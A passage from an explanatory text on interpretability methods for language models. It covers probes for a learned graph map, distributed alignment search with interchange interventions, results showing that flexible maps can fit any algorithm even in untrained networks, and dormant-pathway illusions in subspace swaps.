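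Matsutani and colleagues placed up to 32 solved demonstrations before the question, each with the fruits in different places. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models they examined in detail, on all five types of graph. To find the map, they used a constrained probe that gives two fruits u and v a probability of being neighbours equal to

p = σ(β − ‖Wᵀ(h_u − h_v)‖²)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a trained offset, and W maps the hidden states to two dimensions for most of the graphs. This is the structural probe's distance with a different loss. The probe did equally well with and without demonstrations, so the improvement in accuracy did not come from a better map.

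Erasure did have a larger effect with demonstrations than without them. To measure the effect, Matsutani and colleagues took the fall in the probability of the correct answer after 20 rounds and subtracted the fall after a random removal that matched both the number of dimensions and the size of the change. They conclude that demonstrations lead the model to make greater, though still partial, use of the map. They did not test the removal of other task-relevant information as a control, and they acknowledge that shortcuts such as eliminating candidates also contribute to the better answers.

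This result is compatible with Arditi's account of where the map comes from. Neighbour mixing could create the map as a by-product, and later layers could still read it when the task requires more than copying. The evidence that later layers read the map is much weaker in the original task, where copying is enough.

### Swapping a value between prompts

Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable. The method then searches for a subspace of the hidden states that plays the same role as the variable.

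Take the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". One possible algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other one. If the researcher replaces this variable with its value from a prompt where the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The corresponding change to the model is

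h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

This is the same operation as moving a prompt within a subspace, but Q is trained differently. Gradient descent adjusts Q, with the model's weights frozen, until the altered model gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on test prompts after which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

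Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran this search on Pythia-410M at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With a linear map, the swaps worked nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model. Their accuracy rose along with the model's own, as one would expect if the model gradually acquired the variable.

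They also repeated an experiment from the original work on the method. A three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation (equal or unequal), and the hypothesised variables recorded whether the inputs in each pair were equal. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original work.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

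That decline disappeared when Sutter and colleagues replaced the linear map with an invertible neural network, and the swaps worked almost perfectly at every layer. With the most flexible map, more than 80 per cent of the swaps also worked in a copy of the network with random weights. Untrained Pythia models of every size tested matched the algorithm for Juana and Kristi perfectly. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters could also be aligned with it, even though they could not do the task.

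Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map always exists under certain conditions. Suppose that every prompt has a different hidden state at the chosen layer, and that every possible answer has some hidden state that produces it. An invertible map can then split each prompt's hidden state into the value of the variable and a code for the prompt. Swapping the value creates a combination that no prompt produced. The inverse map has to send this combination to some hidden state, and a flexible enough map can send it to one that produces the predicted answer, even if the network has no such variable.

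The proof also assumes a countable set of possible inputs, layers that can follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and a network that solves the task. The experiments with untrained models go beyond the proof, because those models do not solve the task. However, for one algorithm, which began by copying the first input, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

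Overly powerful probes raise a similar problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical discussion of the theorem, notes that people had presumed causal requirements would rule out trivial claims about which computation a system performs. The theorem shows that these requirements don't rule them out if the map can take any form.

One could object that the proof shows that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. The experiments partly support this. The flexible maps failed when the test prompts contained different names from the training prompts. But they worked on new sentences when the names were the same, so a random split would not have exposed the problem. The researcher has to hold out whole names, just as a study of slopes has to hold out whole lines.

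Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model represents the variable linearly. Without such evidence, they see no principled way to choose the map's complexity. Even their linear maps were sometimes more accurate on swaps than the model was on ordinary prompts, which suggests that linear maps can also contribute to the score themselves. It therefore seems sensible to fit the same map to an untrained copy of the model and report both models' scores over a range of map complexities.

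### Dormant pathways

A linear swap can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is 1 for reading and −1 for swimming, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond to any other value. The third also holds the activity, and later layers do use it. The model answers "reading" when the score

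2 × second number + third number

is positive, and "swimming" when it is negative. A swimming prompt has the hidden state (−1, 0, −1) and a score of −1, while a reading prompt has (1, 0, 1) and a score of 1.

Swapping the component along the direction halfway between the first two numbers changes the swimming prompt to (0, 1, −1). Its score rises to 1, and the model answers "reading". In ordinary runs the answer depends on neither of those two numbers, even though the swap looks like a complete success. During the swap, the first number supplied the information about the activity, and the second, a normally dormant pathway, carried it to the output. Removing the direction is no more reliable as a test, because it changes the score to 0 for both prompts.

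Makelov, Lange and colleagues described the risk in 2024 as an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply the same year. Geiger, whose group developed the alignment search, co-wrote both papers.

A good defence of subspace swaps is that a direction can include an ignored component and still be correct. The direction from the swimming prompt to the reading prompt is (1, 0, 1). It includes the ignored first number, but swapping along it turns one natural hidden state into the other. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by dropping the ignored number from each direction. Swapping the third number alone still changes the answer to "reading", while swapping the second number alone exchanges 0 for 0 and changes nothing. This check is harder in a real transformer, because many later modules read the same hidden state, and a direction that one of them ignores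 may matter to another.

A pathway that is dormant for one set of prompts may also be active for others. For example, the second number might hold the activity when a prompt describes it indirectly. The swap would then affect the output through a real route, though not the one the tested prompts use. Running the search on more varied prompts would help detect this.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that this danger also arises outside invented examples. Some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. With a map that combined a rotation and a further linear step, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation does not prove that the model lacks the hypothesised variable, since the model may represent it non-linearly. The paper therefore still recommends trying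 more expressive maps on demanding tasks when simple methods fail.
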